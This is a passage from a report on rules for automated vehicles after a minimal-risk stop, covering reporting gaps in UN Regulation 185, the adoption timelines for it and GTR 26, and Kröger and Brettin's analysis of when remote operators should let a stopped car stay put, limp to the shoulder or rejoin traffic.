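The largest gap is in reporting. Manufacturers must report when an ADS fails to achieve a mitigated risk condition that was necessary. In a comment summarized by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out that this item doesn't require a report when the vehicle achieves the condition in an unsafe place, or when it conflicts with other traffic on the way. For example, unless another reporting duty applied, a manufacturer wouldn't have to report that its cars regularly achieved the condition by stopping across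 the entrance to a fire station. The rules also don't define an unsafe stopping place.

SAE's reading follows the text, and a manufacturer can reasonably ask regulators to define an unsafe stop before requiring reports of one. But regulators could use a simple rule that asks manufacturers to report every stop in a traffic lane that lasts more than two minutes, then judge for themselves which stops were unsafe.

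The drafters know that this part is unfinished. One proposal in April 2026 was to leave out an explanation of the mitigated risk condition until the next phase of work, because the experts had not fully explored how the two kinds of feature would differ, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. On September 22, the United Kingdom submitted a list of open questions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers

- the definition of the mitigated risk condition and how to assess its risk;
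- whether and how a driving feature should deactivate afterward;
- the obligations that continue after the stop, including data recording and reports to the authorities.

The British paper also sorts the reasons for such a stop into collisions, faults, remote termination, ODD exits and failed handovers to a fallback user. Collisions deserve their own category, as the Cruise crash shows. Moving to a better place usually reduces the risk after a fault or an ODD exit, but after a collision it could injure someone lying beside or beneath the vehicle.

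Regulation 185 is not yet law. The depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force the same day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate for the new rules, about a month after the June vote, but the formal procedure for this regulation takes longer.

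GTR 26 falls under a different agreement, from 1998, and has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each party to the agreement is expected to start its own process for bringing all or part of the regulation into national law. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include interactions with emergency responders and behavior after a crash. The agency will accept comments until July 31, 2027.

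### Staying, limping on or rejoining traffic

Kröger and Brettin consider privately owned cars for which a remote intervention operator (the EU's term for a person who helps the stopped vehicle from a distance) decides what happens after the stop. The operator first needs to know why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin list 27 possible causes. Seventeen are driving failures inside the ODD, ranging from a broken sensor or a lost radio link to flash ice. Four concern the limits of the ODD, and six are unexpected, such as misbehaving passengers.

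A health check then establishes whether the cause of the stop has gone. If so, the car may be able to rejoin traffic. Otherwise, the operator can leave the car where it is or let it limp to a better place, such as the shoulder or the next exit.

The legal provisions that Kröger and Brettin compare differ mainly in how much they leave to the machine:

| Rule | Who clears the vehicle to leave | If the ADS cannot manage alone |
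|---|---|---|
| EU | The ADS through self-checks, an operator on board or at a distance, or both | The manufacturer's manual sets out the procedure |
| Germany | A technical supervisor, who approves a maneuver the ADS has proposed or picks one of several | A person suggests another maneuver if the car asks, and carries it out if the ADS accepts it, switching the ADS off if necessary |
| Switzerland | An operator, in much the same way as in Germany | Only a driver at the scene may move the car |
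| ISO 23793-1 | Always a human | Not specified |

Under the EU regulation, a car could apparently confirm by itself that it is safe to move again, whereas the ISO standard always requires a person to do this. The Swiss rule is the most cautious about moving a damaged car, but also the slowest, because someone has to travel to the car. None of the three legal systems has a rule for how to remove a car whose fault persists.

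The EU's condition is that the cause of the stop "is no longer present". This works well when a visibility sensor can confirm that fog has lifted or a mechanic has replaced a loose connector, but badly when a learned component has misread a scene. Suppose the highway car stops because its camera and lidar networks give conflicting results for an overturned truck. The self-check finds no fault, because there is none. Once a tow truck has removed the obstacle, the results match again, and the car passes every test with the same insufficiency it had before. If nobody can explain the conflict, passing the self-check is no reason to trust the networks at 110 km/h. Letting the car go may still be reasonable because such trucks are rare, but the operator should then record that only the scene has changed, and the manufacturer should treat the stop as a defect report.

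Even a car with no faults may be safer staying on the shoulder than rejoining a highway from a standstill. If it accelerates at 2 meters per second squared, it needs 15 seconds and 225 meters to reach a traffic speed of 30 meters per second. A vehicle approaching at a steady 30 meters per second covers 450 meters in that time, so it has to be more than 225 meters behind when the car pulls out. That distance is beyond the range of the radar on the UNICAR*agil* prototypes. The car can build up speed on the shoulder first if the shoulder is long and clear enough.

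Kröger and Brettin see a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a highway traffic lane. If it stopped at an ODD limit or for an unexpected reason, the operator should check immediately whether it can drive on. If a subsystem failed, the operator should find out whether the car can limp to the shoulder. They warn that moving the car can make matters worse, because the connection may drop halfway or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Setting off again may also confuse drivers who have started to steer around the stationary car.

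The choice comes down to how long the car would otherwise wait. Let m be the risk of moving, s₁ the risk per minute in the present position and s₂ the risk per minute in the new one. Moving is worthwhile if the remaining wait T satisfies

T > m / (s₁ − s₂).

The invented figures used earlier for the highway car give 5 serious crashes per million stops for each minute in the lane and 0.5 for each minute on the shoulder. If moving the car to the shoulder carries a risk of 30 in a million, the move reduces the total risk only when the wait would exceed about 7 minutes. If the operator knows that the police will close the lane in five minutes, the car should therefore stay where it is.

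On urban and rural roads, lower speeds make waiting less risky, but Kröger and Brettin would still move the car out of the lane if its condition allows. When the car is on the shoulder, the operator usually has time to arrange a recovery.

To see how such decisions unfold, they drew scenario trees for five of the causes in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failed internal power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. In most of the cases, the car could start its MRM safely and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for, which led the experts to ask whether someone should monitor such cars continuously from outside. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees don't show how likely each outcome is.

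Many branches end with the car temporarily returning to traffic to reduce risk, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. This puts additional responsibility on the operator, who may have had nothing to do for hours, may be looking after several cars, and has to understand an unfamiliar scene within minutes. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, at least until operators gain experience. They also find it paradoxical that a system meant to remove human error relies on a human for its hardest cases.

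The operator's information is also a weak point, because most of it comes from the stopped car's own sensors. If the operator's screen lists the objects the ADS has detected, it repeats any perception errors. After the Cruise collision, such a list would have omitted the pedestrian, although the left-side camera image showed her legs. EU rules already require vision systems inside and outside the vehicle when a remote operator is part of the safety concept. Before a car restarts after a collision, the operator should have to check unprocessed images of the area all around it. If a camera is dirty or broken, or the view under the car is blocked, someone at the scene should look instead.

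A manufacturer can spare the operator much of the remaining work by preparing for partial failures. If it has tested a degraded mode for driving without the main lidar, the operator only has to confirm that this is the fault and let the car continue at up to 84 km/h. Without such a mode, the operator has to judge from a control room what a damaged car can still do while traffic builds up behind it.
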